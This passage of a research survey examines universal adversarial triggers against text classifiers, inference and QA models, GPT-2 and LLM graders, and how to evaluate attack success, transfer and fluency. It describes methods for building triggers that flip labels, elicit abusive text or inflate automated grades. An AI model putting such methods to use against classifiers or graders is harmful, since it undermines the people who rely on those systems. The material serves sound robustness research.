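Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, tried to build label validity into the search. Their fact-checking model reads a claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They collected the three best one-word triggers for each of the six possible changes of label. Of these 18 words, eight were negations such as "nothing" and "nowhere".

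They then added a second term to the first-order estimate:

$$\arg\min_{v}\;(e_v-e_u)\cdot\nabla_{e_u}L+(o_v-o_u)\cdot\nabla_{o_u}L'$$

The first term is the usual estimate for replacing token $u$ with token $v$. The second is the same estimate for another model, which scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. In the second term, $o_u$ and $o_v$ are the tokens' embeddings in that model, and $L'$ is low when the model scores the claims with and without the trigger as very similar.

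With the similarity term, only one of the 18 best triggers was a negation, and the attack became much weaker. On supported claims, the model's F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.938 without a trigger. The ten best triggers for making the model answer "refutes" lowered it to an average of 0.060 without the similarity term and 0.702 with it.

That gap suggests that much of the attack's strength came from changing what the claims said. It doesn't measure how many of the original successes were false, because the similarity term may also exclude words that would have fooled the model without changing a claim's meaning. Results under the similarity term also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.237, so some of those triggers were probably much more damaging than the average.

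A similarity score cannot replace human labels. In another fact-checking study, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), people judged that only 11% of the adversarial examples kept their meaning, far fewer than the automatic score would lead one to expect. That score averages over sentences, so changing one sentence in a long text has little effect on it. One edit changed "athlete" to "maid" in the sentence "Teck was a professional athlete".

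Results from human evaluation are also hard to compare across papers. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* reports that its attack kept the correct label in 59% of the cases people checked, compared with 50% for a rival attack. According to the paper, such rates depend on the instructions raters receive and how lenient they are, and no standard settings exist.

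### What strict similarity rules leave

Ebrahimi and colleagues show that strict rules can leave few possible attacks. Their character edits had little effect on human readers. In a test with 600 news items, half of them altered, people's median accuracy at naming the topic was 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on altered ones. Whole-word swaps are more likely to change the meaning, so the researchers allowed them only when the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out replacing stop words or swapping one form of a word for another.

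HotFlip then fooled a film-review classifier on 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly, by swapping one or two words in each. One of them, a scathing review, calls "enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film. Replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's label, although the review was still negative.

A one-word trigger, which doesn't have to resemble an original word, lowered another classifier's accuracy on positive reviews by 40 percentage points. The comparison is loose because the classifiers differed and one attack replaces words while the other adds them. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the rules better in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They kept TextFooler's search method, raised its similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar checker. These changes lowered the success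 rate from over 80% to under 20%.

Morris and colleagues also argue that the wording of the question to raters matters. People asked whether two passages are "similar" may say yes because only a few words differ. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those from a genetic-algorithm attack averaged 2.70.

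Requiring a trigger to preserve meaning is too strict in one respect, because added words usually add some meaning. The requirement should be that the correct label stays the same. For example, a trigger about energy efficiency changes the content of a film review without changing its verdict. An edit can also keep the meaning but change the correct label. In an example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "why" with "wherefore" may do this for a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English.

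### Making a trigger fluent

Whether a trigger also has to read naturally depends on who will see it. Five odd words in front of a spam e-mail don't change its correct label, and they may not matter to a sender who only wants to get past the filter. On a review site with human moderators, odd words could reveal the attack.

Researchers usually measure fluency with perplexity, which expresses how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a string of $n$ tokens,

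$$\mathrm{PPL}(t_1,\dots,t_n)=\exp\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$ is the probability the language model gives to token $t_i$ after reading the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary sentences tend to score low and random words high, which is also why a defender can use perplexity as a detector. The score depends on the language model, so figures from different models aren't comparable.

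Song and colleagues made fluent triggers with a text generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a phrase. At each step of the search, they used the gradient of the classifier's loss, passed back through the generator, to adjust the vector instead of the tokens, then generated a new phrase. A limit on how far the vector may move from its starting point keeps the phrases close to normal English. After 256 starts, they chose the trigger with the lowest value of $m_1+0.05\,m_2$, where $m_1$ is the classifier's remaining accuracy and $m_2$ is the logarithm of the trigger's perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model. One trigger, "combined energy efficiency", lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 20.0%.

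Zhang and colleagues used BERT, which can predict a hidden word from the words on both sides. They start with a row of blanks as the trigger, pick a position at random and use BERT to propose a word for it. They then keep or reject the word using a rule that takes into account how the trigger affects the classifier on a batch of reviews. Repeating this many times produces a trigger that is likely according to BERT and causes the classifier to make errors.

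Arockiaraj and colleagues, who posted their paper in May 2026, kept the usual gradient shortlist and filtered it by part of speech. A three-word trigger has to follow a common pattern, such as adverb, adjective, noun. Beam search then looks for the highest value of

$$\text{score}=L-0.00005\cdot\mathrm{PPL}+5$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss against the correct label. The 5 is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The weight on perplexity is small: a candidate whose perplexity is 10,000 higher loses only 0.5 points. The formula therefore penalises gibberish heavily but barely separates an awkward phrase from a good one.

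### What fluency costs

The table compares each fluent method with the search of Wallace and colleagues, using results for both from the same paper. The figures are percentages of short film reviews that the model still classified correctly. Those for Zhang and colleagues are derived from their success rates on reviews the model initially got right.

| Study and trigger length | Positive reviews: fluent | Positive reviews: gradient search | Negative reviews: fluent | Negative reviews: gradient search |
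|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, 3 words | 43.0% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| Song and colleagues, 5 words | 25.9% | 10.7% | 17.1% | 5.3% |
| Song and colleagues, 8 words | 27.0% | 15.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 6 words (positive) or 9 (negative) | 19.9% | 10.9% | 26.0% | 15.7% |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues, 3 words | 4% | 8.6% | 12.1% | 9.3% |

In Song and colleagues' tests, requiring triggers to be fluent weakened the attack by 6 to 24 points. Making the trigger longer can make up for some of this loss. On negative reviews, their eight-word fluent trigger did slightly more damage than the three-word trigger from the gradient search.

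Choosing a more fluent trigger from the candidates weakened the attack very little. Ignoring perplexity in the final choice lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on positive reviews and 0.9 on negative ones, but it raised the perplexity of the trigger for positive reviews from roughly 940 to 6,600. Among the 256 candidates for one trigger, fluency and attack success were almost uncorrelated (−0.08). Most of the loss in attack success must therefore come from restricting the search to phrases the generator can produce, or from differences between the two search methods.

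Zhang and colleagues' fluent triggers were about 10 points weaker on short reviews. Zhang and colleagues write at one point that the triggers had a higher success rate, but the rate they report is lower in all four comparisons. The triggers also include words such as "amazing", "enjoyable" and "unfunny", so some of the changed labels may be correct.

Arockiaraj and colleagues' triggers in the last row, where fluency seems to make the attack stronger, are openly opinions. One aimed at negative reviews is "wondrously radiant vitality". It reads well because praise is easy to phrase as an adverb, an adjective and a noun, and it works for the same reason as "amazing". Without a ban on sentiment words, we can't infer much from the result about whether a fluent phrase can mislead a model that classifies opinions correctly.

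In inference tasks, fluent triggers can even make the original labels less valid, because a reader who might ignore a meaningless string will probably read a fluent one as part of the sentence's claim. Song and colleagues' trigger "he was jailed" cut accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.8% to 0.06%. Placed before "Some men are playing a sport", it adds a claim that the soccer caption doesn't support, so neutral is a reasonable answer. The best of 256 random phrases from their generator, found without gradients, cut accuracy to 0.09%. We would expect attacks to succeed this easily if nearly any added claim changed the correct label, but a fragile model could also explain the result.

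### Whether people find the triggers natural

The fluent triggers scored better on automatic measures, sometimes by a small margin. One grammar checker found an error rate of 12.5% per word in Song and colleagues' sentiment triggers and 15.6% in those from the gradient search. Another found 21.9% and 28.1%. Zhang and colleagues also report that their triggers had fewer grammatical errors and lower perplexity than those from the gradient search. Arockiaraj and colleagues used perplexity in their search but ran no human study, so they called their triggers "sensible" on their own judgement.

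In the other two studies, raters saw a fluent trigger beside one from the gradient search and judged which was more natural. Those who didn't choose the fluent trigger chose the other one or weren't sure.

| Study | Preferred the fluent trigger on its own | Preferred it when attached to a text |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 77.8% | 61.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 78.6% | 71.4% |

These preferences show only that raters favoured the fluent triggers over strings like "drown soggy timeout". Song and colleagues also showed raters one text at a time and asked whether it was natural. The raters said yes for 44.3% of texts with a fluent trigger, 22.8% of those with a gradient-search trigger and 83.1% of unaltered texts. Fluent triggers are harder to spot than gradient-search ones, but raters still judged about half of the texts containing them to be unnatural.

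### Rewriting the string partway through

Another way to get readable text is to have a language model rewrite the string. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tried this on the harmless task of finding one suffix that makes a small model, Gemma-2-2B, answer English prompts in German. Halfway through the search, a second language model rewrites the current suffix as coherent text of the same length, and the search continues from that version. Akar built each suffix on 20 prompts and tested it on 30 others.

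| Rewriting model | No rewrite | Rewrite halfway | Rewrite only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.3% | 96.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 83.3% | 0.0% |

The effect was larger with a rewrite halfway through, perhaps because the new text gave the search a better starting point. Akar used one fixed random seed for these runs. Each prompt counts for 3.3 points, so the smaller gain amounts to three prompts.

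However, the final suffix may no longer be readable, because the search resumes after the rewrite and replaces tokens without regard to fluency. Akar notes that the search doesn't preserve coherence between tokens. The runs with a rewrite only at the end test readable text better, because no search follows. In those runs, GPT-5.5 kept almost all of the effect and Llama-3.1-8B lost all of it.

Even a readable suffix that works may not be adversarial. If the rewritten text asks for an answer in German, a model that answers in German has correctly followed an instruction. Someone has to read the altered input and decide what the correct output would be, as with "nobody".

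## Measuring success on new inputs and new models

A trigger's success rate on the batch used to find it usually overestimates its success on new texts, because the search can overfit that batch. A tester therefore needs to measure success on texts not used in the search and, to check for transfer, on another model as well.

### Setting up the test

The tester first splits the inputs into one set for the search and another for the final test. A tester who has to choose among several triggers needs a third set for that choice. Suppose ten triggers each get 50% of spam past a filter in the long run, and the tester tries each on its own sample of 100 e-mails. By luck alone, the best of the ten will get about 58 e-mails through on average. If the tester picks that trigger and reports 58%, the reported success rate is eight points too high, even though the search used none of those e-mails.

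Spammers often send one message many times with small changes. If some copies are in the search set and others in the test set, the test inputs aren't really new, so all versions of a message belong in the same set.

The tester then fixes the trigger, decides what will count as success, and adds the same string to every test input. They also run the model on the same inputs with no added text, to count how many it gets wrong anyway. As a second control, they add random tokens, in the same number and place as the trigger, to measure how much damage any odd string would do. One random string may be unusually harmful, so it is better to draw twenty and report the average and the worst. For readable triggers, the equivalent control is a neutral note, such as a line about where a document is filed.

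Results should include counts as well as percentages. A trigger that gets 620 of 1,000 e-mails through and one that gets 31 of 50 through both have a 62% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval is about 59% to 65% for the first and about 47% to 75% for the second. These intervals account only for the uncertainty from sampling e-mails. A second search from a different random start would probably find a different trigger, so the tester should repeat the whole search a few times and report every result.

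### What the percentage is a percentage of

Wallace and colleagues used "zoning tapping fiennes" to reduce accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, a drop that can be expressed as several quite different percentages.

If a model correctly labels 862 of 1,000 positive reviews without the trigger and 291 with it, its accuracy drops by 57.1 percentage points. The error rate with the trigger is 70.9%, but this includes reviews that the model gets wrong without any attack. The attack success rate usually counts only the reviews that the model labels correctly without the trigger. If no wrong answer became right, the trigger flipped 571 of those 862 answers, or about 66%.

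That condition matters because accuracy figures don't show which reviews changed. If accuracy is $a$ before the attack and $b$ after it, the share of originally correct answers that flipped lies between

$$\frac{a-b}{a}\quad\text{and}\quad\min\left(1,\frac{1-b}{a}\right)$$

Reaching the upper limit of 82% would require all 138 wrong answers to become right. That is very unlikely with a trigger that pushes predictions towards "negative", since the wrong answers were already negative. For other attacks the range may be harder to narrow, so a tester should save the model's prediction for each input, with and without the trigger.

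The choice of inputs can change the figure even more. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger to every review, half of them negative, and accuracy on the negative ones rises from 86.6% to 97% (an invented figure). Overall accuracy then falls from 86.4% to about 63%, a drop of only 23 points. The trigger lowers accuracy on positive reviews as much as before, but including the negative reviews in the average makes the drop much smaller.

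The table applies the first three measures to all four of the sentiment attacks. The last column assumes that no wrong answer became right.

| Classifier and reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points | Error rate after | Correct answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, positive | 86.2% | 29.1% | 57.1 | 70.9% | 66.2% |
| Word-level, negative | 86.6% | 23.6% | 63.0 | 76.4% | 72.7% |
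| Character-level, positive | 89.1% | 51.5% | 37.6 | 48.5% | 42.2% |
| Character-level, negative | 90.1% | 52.2% | 37.9 | 47.8% | 42.1% |

Most of the character-level classifier's apparent advantage in robustness may come from the shorter trigger used against it, which was one "word" instead of three. A one-word trigger left a word-level classifier with 46% accuracy on positive reviews.

### One word in front of a hypothesis

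Wallace and colleagues used the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, to find one-word inference triggers such as "nobody". They left a third model, DA-ELMo, out of the search. It has the same design as DA but uses ELMo embeddings. The table gives accuracy without a trigger, then the average accuracy with the five best words for each correct label.

| Correct label | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
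| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.1% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

Adding any one of the five words reduces entailment accuracy to nearly zero. The fall from 89.94% to 0.55% in the paper's abstract is the average over the three models for "championship", and the average for "nobody" is 0.23%. Some of the changed predictions may be correct, because the added word can change what the sentence claims.

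Accuracy fell far less on contradiction pairs. The largest drop came from "joyously", which lowered DA-ELMo's accuracy on them from 85.2% to 60.7%. How successful these attacks look also depends on the goal function. "Impress" made DA mislabel 36% of contradiction pairs, but DA called nearly all of those "neutral". DA called 5.1% of contradiction pairs "entailment" without a trigger and between 0.03% and 2.9% with the five trigger words, so a tester who counted only "entailment" as success would conclude that the words made the model safer.

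### Making a model give a chosen answer

The reading-comprehension attack has a stricter goal. The model takes a question and a paragraph and copies a phrase from the paragraph as its answer. Wallace and colleagues put a target answer inside the trigger, for example "january 2014" for "when" questions and "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for the words around it. They counted a success only if the model's answer exactly matched the target.

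Under this rule, the attack fails if the trigger makes the model answer "in new york" or give any other wrong answer, so the success rate leaves out some of the damage. The denominator includes every question of the given type, even those the model got wrong without the trigger, so the success rate is not the share of correct answers flipped.

The main model attacked was BiDAF, which is fairly simple. The table shows how often it gave exactly the right answer without an attack, and how often it gave the target answer when only that answer was added and when the full trigger was added.

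| Question type | Questions | Right answer, no attack | Target answer, answer alone added | Target answer, full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 155 | 32.3% | 0.6% | 31.6% |
| Who | 1,109 | 72.5% | 13.8% | 48.3% |
| When | 713 | 80.6% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Where | 478 | 60.0% | 16.9% | 46.7% |

Adding only the answer, without the rest of the trigger, is a useful control because a model may answer a "when" question with a new date just because it is in the text. The "why" trigger has the lowest raw success rate, but the "when" trigger improves least on this control. The words around its answer add only 15 points, compared with 31 for the "why" trigger.

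That result is less certain because there are only 155 "why" questions. The 31.6% rate is 49 of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 39%. Placing this trigger at the end of the paragraph instead of the front makes it succeed on only nine more questions. The improvement is probably real if those nine were the only ones that changed, but it could easily be chance if the trigger started working on 40 questions and stopped working on 31.

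Shuffling a trigger's words is another control, since it keeps the vocabulary and length the same. Wallace and colleagues tested a second set of triggers, built on two copies of BiDAF, by reordering the words around the target answer ten times. The "where" trigger kept most of its effect, falling from 42.9% to an average of 34.8%, but the "why" trigger fell from 31.6% to 1.7%.

The triggers also worked with target answers not used in the search. With "april 2015" in place of "january 2014", the "when" trigger succeeded on 45.3% of questions. The "where" trigger succeeded on 49.2% with "los angeles" in place of "new york". An attacker could reuse the surrounding words for a different false answer without another search.

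### Counting samples instead of inputs

The last of the 2019 attacks made GPT-2, an early language model, write abusive text. Wallace and colleagues found a six-token trigger using the smallest version of the model, which has 117 million parameters. They read 100 samples of its output and judged 63% explicitly abusive. The same trigger produced such text in 58% of samples from the version with 345 million parameters, which they had not used in the search. One word from the trigger, used alone, produced it in only 2% of samples.

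With 100 samples each, the difference between 63% and 58% could easily be chance. The labels are also subjective. Each sample got one label, but the four category shares printed for the smaller model add up to 110%, so at least one share must be wrong.

The denominator is a bigger problem, because each of these samples began with the trigger alone, with no user text after it. The percentages therefore measure how often one fixed prompt led to abusive output, and are little evidence of how often the trigger works across different inputs. The paper includes examples in which the trigger worked with user text added, but measuring a rate across inputs would require many different texts, with several samples for each.

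### A better-designed test

Liu and colleagues' October 2026 study of Jev avoids most of these problems in its document-classification experiments. Each of the nine datasets has one yes/no question, such as whether a news item is about sport. The researchers kept only documents for which the correct answer was "yes" and Jev gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.8. They then randomly drew ten of these documents per dataset for the universal search and 30 others for the test (24 in one dataset).

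They also drew 20 more documents per dataset for input-specific attacks. No document was in more than one of these groups.

Jev can return slightly different probabilities when asked the same thing twice. The researchers therefore sent ten queries for each test document and counted the answer as flipped only if most of the responses were "no". They did not use any of these queries to choose the suffix.

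To keep the correct answer the same, the suffixes could not contain words related to the subject of the question. A suffix for the sports question, for example, could not mention teams or matches. The study also tested film reviews, where a suffix flipped 13 of 30, but left them out of the totals because added text can change a review's sentiment.

The universal suffixes succeeded on 114 of 264 test documents, or 43% (95% interval: 37% to 49%). Jev got all 264 right with no suffix and with a neutral note. A control with no flips in 264 documents could still have a true flip rate of up to about 1.4%, far below 43%. Shuffling the tokens of each suffix produced no flips, and neither did the text that every search started from.

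Since Jev answered every test document correctly without a suffix, the 43% is the share of correct answers that flipped. The comparable figure for "zoning tapping fiennes" is 66%, although the tasks and the attacker's access were very different. Limiting the test to confident answers probably made the rate lower than it would be across all correct answers.

When the researchers sent ten fresh queries for each document, the same suffixes flipped 122 documents instead of 114. This difference of three percentage points roughly indicates how much the model's randomness affects the result.

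The published interval is too narrow for predicting the flip rate on a tenth dataset. It treats the 264 documents as independent, but all the documents in a dataset share one suffix, and the flip rate ranged from 10% on two datasets to 67% on patents. If we treat the nine rates as the data, the interval for the average widens to about 27–60%. The study ran only one universal search per dataset, so a low flip rate could mean that the dataset is hard to attack or that the search went badly.

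### How a shared suffix can beat a tailored one

The separate searches for individual documents flipped 58 of 180 documents (32%), where a flip counted if at least two of three extra queries confirmed it. Under a rule like the one for universal suffixes, a majority of ten fresh queries, the number falls to 50 (28%). The gap between shared and tailored suffixes is then 15 points.

The shared suffixes came from much longer searches. A per-document search could send 2,000 queries and so test at most 2,000 suffixes. A universal search could test 5,000 suffixes on ten documents each, using about 50,000 queries.

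This can reverse the expected order, as an invented example shows. Suppose one candidate suffix in 4,000 flips the same 60% of documents, and all the others flip none. A per-document search that tries 2,000 random candidates has a 39% chance of finding a working one, so such searches flip about 24% of documents on average. A universal search that tries 5,000 has a 71% chance of finding a working suffix, which then flips 60% of documents, so it flips about 43% on average. Per-document searches would do equally well if each could also try 5,000 candidates.

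Real searches aren't random, and scoring a suffix on ten documents may also help guide them. If no candidate changes the score much on one document, a search on that document alone has little to guide it. With ten documents, the scores on some will probably change, and the search can build on those changes.

The universal search also uses fewer queries in total if the attacker has more than 25 targets. At these limits, it uses as many queries as 25 separate searches, and attacking further documents requires no more search queries.

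By the study's main figures, the universal suffixes did better than separate per-document searches on four datasets and worse on five. On DBpedia, a set of short encyclopedia entries, the universal suffix flipped 63% of documents and the separate searches flipped 5%. On abstracts of scientific papers, the universal suffix flipped 10% and the separate searches flipped 40%. A tester who wants a fair upper estimate of what input-specific attacks can achieve should start each per-document search from the universal suffix and keep that suffix if the search finds nothing better.

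### Moving a trigger to another model

A tester who moves a trigger to another model has to rerun the controls, because the new model may react differently to any added text.

The most striking result from 2019 is for DA-ELMo, whose accuracy on entailment pairs fell by an average of 90.3 points, slightly more than for the two models used in the search. But transfer was fairly easy in this case, because DA-ELMo shares its design with one of those models and its training data with both.

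Transfer was weaker in reading comprehension. Wallace and colleagues tested their BiDAF triggers on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two variants of BiDAF, one with ELMo embeddings and one that reads characters. They also built triggers on two BiDAF models trained from different random starts, hoping to avoid words that worked only because of quirks in one training run. Each cell below gives three success rates, for the target answer alone, a trigger built on one model, and a trigger built on two models.

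| Question type | QANet | BiDAF with ELMo | BiDAF with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 3.2% / 14.2% / 14.2% | 12.9% / 49.7% / 49.7% | 0.0% / 20.6% / 20.6% |
| Who | 14.5% / 21.9% / 28.9% | 1.0% / 4.2% / 7.3% | 10.4% / 15.4% / 33.5% |
| When | 19.2% / 20.8% / 25.1% | 26.5% / 31.4% / 24.8% | 7.7% / 18.0% / 18.4% |
| Where | 5.4% / 9.4% / 14.4% | 0.6% / 5.9% / 30.7% | 0.2% / 9.4% / 8.4% |

For "why" questions, both searches returned the same trigger. In the other nine comparisons, building the trigger on two models raised the success rate in seven and lowered it in two, and the average rose from 15% to 21%. The largest gain was for "where" questions on the ELMo variant. But the triggers became weaker on the original BiDAF model, where the success rate for "who" questions fell from 48.3% to 34.4%.

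Some of the transfer looks less impressive next to the control, which is the date alone. The one-model "when" trigger succeeded on 20.8% of QANet's answers and the date alone on 19.2%, so the words found by the search added only 1.6 percentage points. On the ELMo variant, the two-model "when" trigger did worse than the date alone.

The "72%" in the paper's abstract comes from the "why" trigger after Wallace and colleagues shortened it by querying the ELMo variant. The figure therefore describes a trigger adjusted to its target, on the smallest set of questions. The same kind of shortening raised the "where" trigger to 51.3% and the "when" trigger to 42.8%, but "who" reached only 9.5%. Anyone repeating this should choose the shortened trigger on one set of questions and measure it on another.

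*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) corrects earlier claims of universal transfer. It reports that triggers aimed at safety training transferred inconsistently among 13 open models, based on three triggers built for each choice of source models. Repeating the search in this way is useful for any task, since a tester with only one trigger can't tell whether transfer failed because the target resists such triggers or because that search went badly.

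### Raising the scores of automatic graders

Developers increasingly use language models to grade text, and a universal phrase can raise the grades. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, tested this on 100 news passages, each with 16 machine-written summaries. They built the phrase one word at a time, each time choosing the word from an English word list that raised the average score most. This search needs only the grader's scores, not its gradients.

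The search for the phrases used FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters, and two summaries for each of 20 passages. The other 80 passages were for testing. Splitting by passage kept the search from seeing any summaries of the test passages. A four-word phrase raised the average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 on a scale from 1 to 5.

A higher score counts as a "flip" only if somebody sets a threshold, so Raina and colleagues also measured rank. They added the phrase to one summary at a time and compared that summary with the 15 unaltered summaries of the same passage. The altered summary's average rank went from 8.5, the middle of the list, to 1.03, almost always first. Rank can exaggerate a modest rise in score when the competing texts have similar scores. Before the attack, the average scores of the 16 summarising systems ranged only from 3.61 to 3.79, so a two-word phrase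 that raised the average to 4.44 was already enough for an average rank of 1.18.

The attack was much weaker when the grader compared two summaries. A phrase built for this format raised the probability that the grader chose the altered summary from 50% to 51.3% for overall quality and to 57.1% for factual consistency.

Transfer to other graders was mixed. The phrase for overall summary quality raised Llama2-7B's average score from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52 and Mistral-7B's from 1.92 to 1.83. On a separate set of dialogues, a phrase that raised scores for continuity transferred well to all three models. Anyone claiming that such phrases transfer should therefore name the grading criterion as well as the model.

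In *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades through neural activity guided adversarial prompting*, Yamamura and Ganguli (2024) used white-box access to a small open model to build suffixes on two essay questions and two prompt templates, then tested them on two other questions and two other templates. The suffixes raised grades there too, and one of them worked on several other models, although it tended to be less effective on the larger of two models from the same family. It consistently helped essays that already had fairly high grades but sometimes lowered the grades of weak ones. Results should be broken down by original grade, because an average gain would hide that difference.

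Some graders decide whether an answer matches a reference solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests such graders with ten fixed answers that have no content, including single punctuation marks and phrases that only announce a solution. None of these can be correct, so every "yes" is an error, and the error rate is the share of all questions that get a "yes".

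On questions from a range of subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted the empty answers 66.2% of the time, averaged over the ten, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 0.7%. These averages understate the threat, because an attacker would use whichever answer worked best, and for GPT-4o that one succeeded 28.9% of the time. As with the ten spam triggers, the highest of ten rates may slightly overstate how well that answer would do on new questions, unless the tester picks the answer on one set of questions and reports its success on another.

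## Comparing token attacks with attacks in other formats

Universal perturbations began as faint patterns added to images. With one pattern, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the labels of 78% to 94% of new images, depending on the network. In text, adding the words "zoning tapping fiennes" flipped about 66% of a film-review classifier's correct answers. These rates don't show that images are easier to attack than text, because the text rate counts only answers that were correct before the attack, and the attackers could change different amounts of the input.

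### A faint pattern that works on most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for a pattern $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\lVert v\rVert_p\le\xi\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $x$ is an image drawn from a distribution $\mu$, and $\hat k(x)$ is the label the network gives it. The left condition limits the pattern's size to $\xi$, and the right condition is the paper's threshold for calling the pattern universal.

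They measured the size of $v$ either as the largest change to any single pixel value, which they limited to 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, or as the length of $v$ as a vector with a coordinate for every pixel value, which they limited to 2,000. Either limit is about 4% of the corresponding figure for an average image, and the pattern is almost invisible.

The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the pattern already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it computes the smallest addition that would change the label and adds it to the pattern. If the pattern now exceeds the size limit, the algorithm replaces it with the closest pattern within the limit. It keeps making passes through the set until the pattern changes enough labels. The algorithm doesn't find the smallest pattern that works, and taking the images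 in a different order gives a different pattern.

The researchers built patterns from 10,000 images and tested them on 50,000 others, using six networks. With the limit applied to each pixel value, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the new images, depending on the network. These rates were never more than two points below those on the images used to build the patterns, so the patterns hardly overfitted. Even a pattern built from 500 images changed the labels of more than 30% of new images on GoogLeNet, which distinguishes 1,000 classes, so at least half the classes had no image among those 500.

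The patterns also transferred to other networks. One built on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks. Across all 30 pairings of a pattern with a network it wasn't built on, the lowest rate was 39%.

These rates count any change of label as a success for the attacker, even a change from a wrong label to the correct one. An image's label can also change to any of 999 others, whereas a film review classified as positive can only be reclassified as negative. Although the attack was untargeted, most of the altered images received one of a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

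### Why pixel size has no counterpart in tokens

Limiting the change in each pixel to 10 on a scale of 255 makes an image attack hard to see and leaves the subject of the picture alone, so the correct label stays the same. A limit of three tokens ensures neither, because three odd words at the front of a review are easy to see, and one word, such as "nobody", may be enough to change the correct label.

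The difference between two token IDs doesn't measure the size of a change from one token to the other, because the IDs are only indices and token 500 need not resemble token 501. Distances between embeddings are more informative, but readers never see embeddings, and words with opposite meanings can have embeddings that are close together.

The pixel attacker can also spread a small change across the whole image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that moving one of them by a single unit changes the loss by only 0.00001. Moving every number by 10 units in the harmful direction then changes the loss by about 15, according to the first-order estimate. The trigger's author instead changes very few positions, but by as much as they like. A sticker on part of the picture, with no limit on its colours, would be a closer counterpart to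 a trigger, although unlike a trigger it hides part of the original input.

An image network takes pictures of one fixed size, so the same pattern fits them all. Texts vary in length, so a pattern with separate values for each position would be too short for some and too long for others. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* explains that this is why Gao and Oates defined universality as using the same change for every token.

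### One vector for every token

Gao and Oates came closest to copying the image attack. Their vector $\delta$ solves

$$\max_{\delta}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(x_i+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

where $L$ is the loss against the correct label, $N$ is the number of texts and $x_i+\delta$ means that $\delta$ is added to the embedding of every token in text $i$. The search takes a gradient step on a batch of texts, then pulls the vector back inside the limit $\epsilon$. It needs no shortlist of candidates, because any vector of the permitted size will do.

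The table shows BERT's scores on three of their four tasks at the largest limit they tried, 0.2. The grammar scores are Matthews correlations, where guessing gives about 0. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | No attack | One random vector | A trained vector for each word | One trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this sentence acceptable English? | 0.585 | 0.578 | 0.346 | 0.168 |
| Is this film review positive? | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.608 | 0.585 |
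| Does this sentence answer the question? | 0.918 | 0.915 | 0.908 | 0.499 |

The random vectors were as long as the trained ones but did almost no damage, so the damage comes from the direction of the change. The fourth column shows that separate vectors for each word did worse than the shared vector, even though an attacker could match the shared vector by setting them all equal to it. The search must therefore have missed the best separate vectors, perhaps because a rare word appears in few batches and its vector gets few updates.

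Whether a model appears robust can depend on the limit chosen. On the question-answering task, accuracy was 0.897 at a limit of 0.1 and 0.844 at 0.15, but fell to 0.499 at 0.2, so a tester who stopped at 0.1 would have called the model robust.

Gao and Oates limited the perturbation to well below the average length of an embedding. As a more meaningful check that the change was small, they compared each token's five nearest neighbours before and after it. On the film reviews, about 84% of the neighbours stayed the same. This measure favours a shared vector, because adding the same vector to every token leaves the straight-line distances between them unchanged. Gao and Oates used cosine similarity, which does change somewhat, but even a random shared vector scored 0.888, compared with 0.719 for random vectors that differed from word to word. The measure also doesn't indicate what a reader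 would notice, since the reader sees the original text either way.

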